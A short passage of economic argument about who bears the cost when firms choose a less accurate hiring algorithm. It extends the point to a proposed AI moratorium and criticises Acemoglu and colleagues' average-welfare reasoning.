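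Job applicants are in a similar position. A firm that wrongly rejects a good applicant can often hire another nearly as good, so it may hardly notice the error. The rejected applicant loses the job and will probably never learn that the firm had a better algorithm available. A firm that chooses the less accurate algorithm should at least have measured how well its own staff decide with each, because the justification for that choice depends on how they respond.

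The proposal for a moratorium raises the same question on a larger scale. People without good AI advice during the moratorium could make worse decisions about their health or savings for years. Acemoglu and colleagues give these losses no weight because they judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, and losses over a finite period don't change that average.
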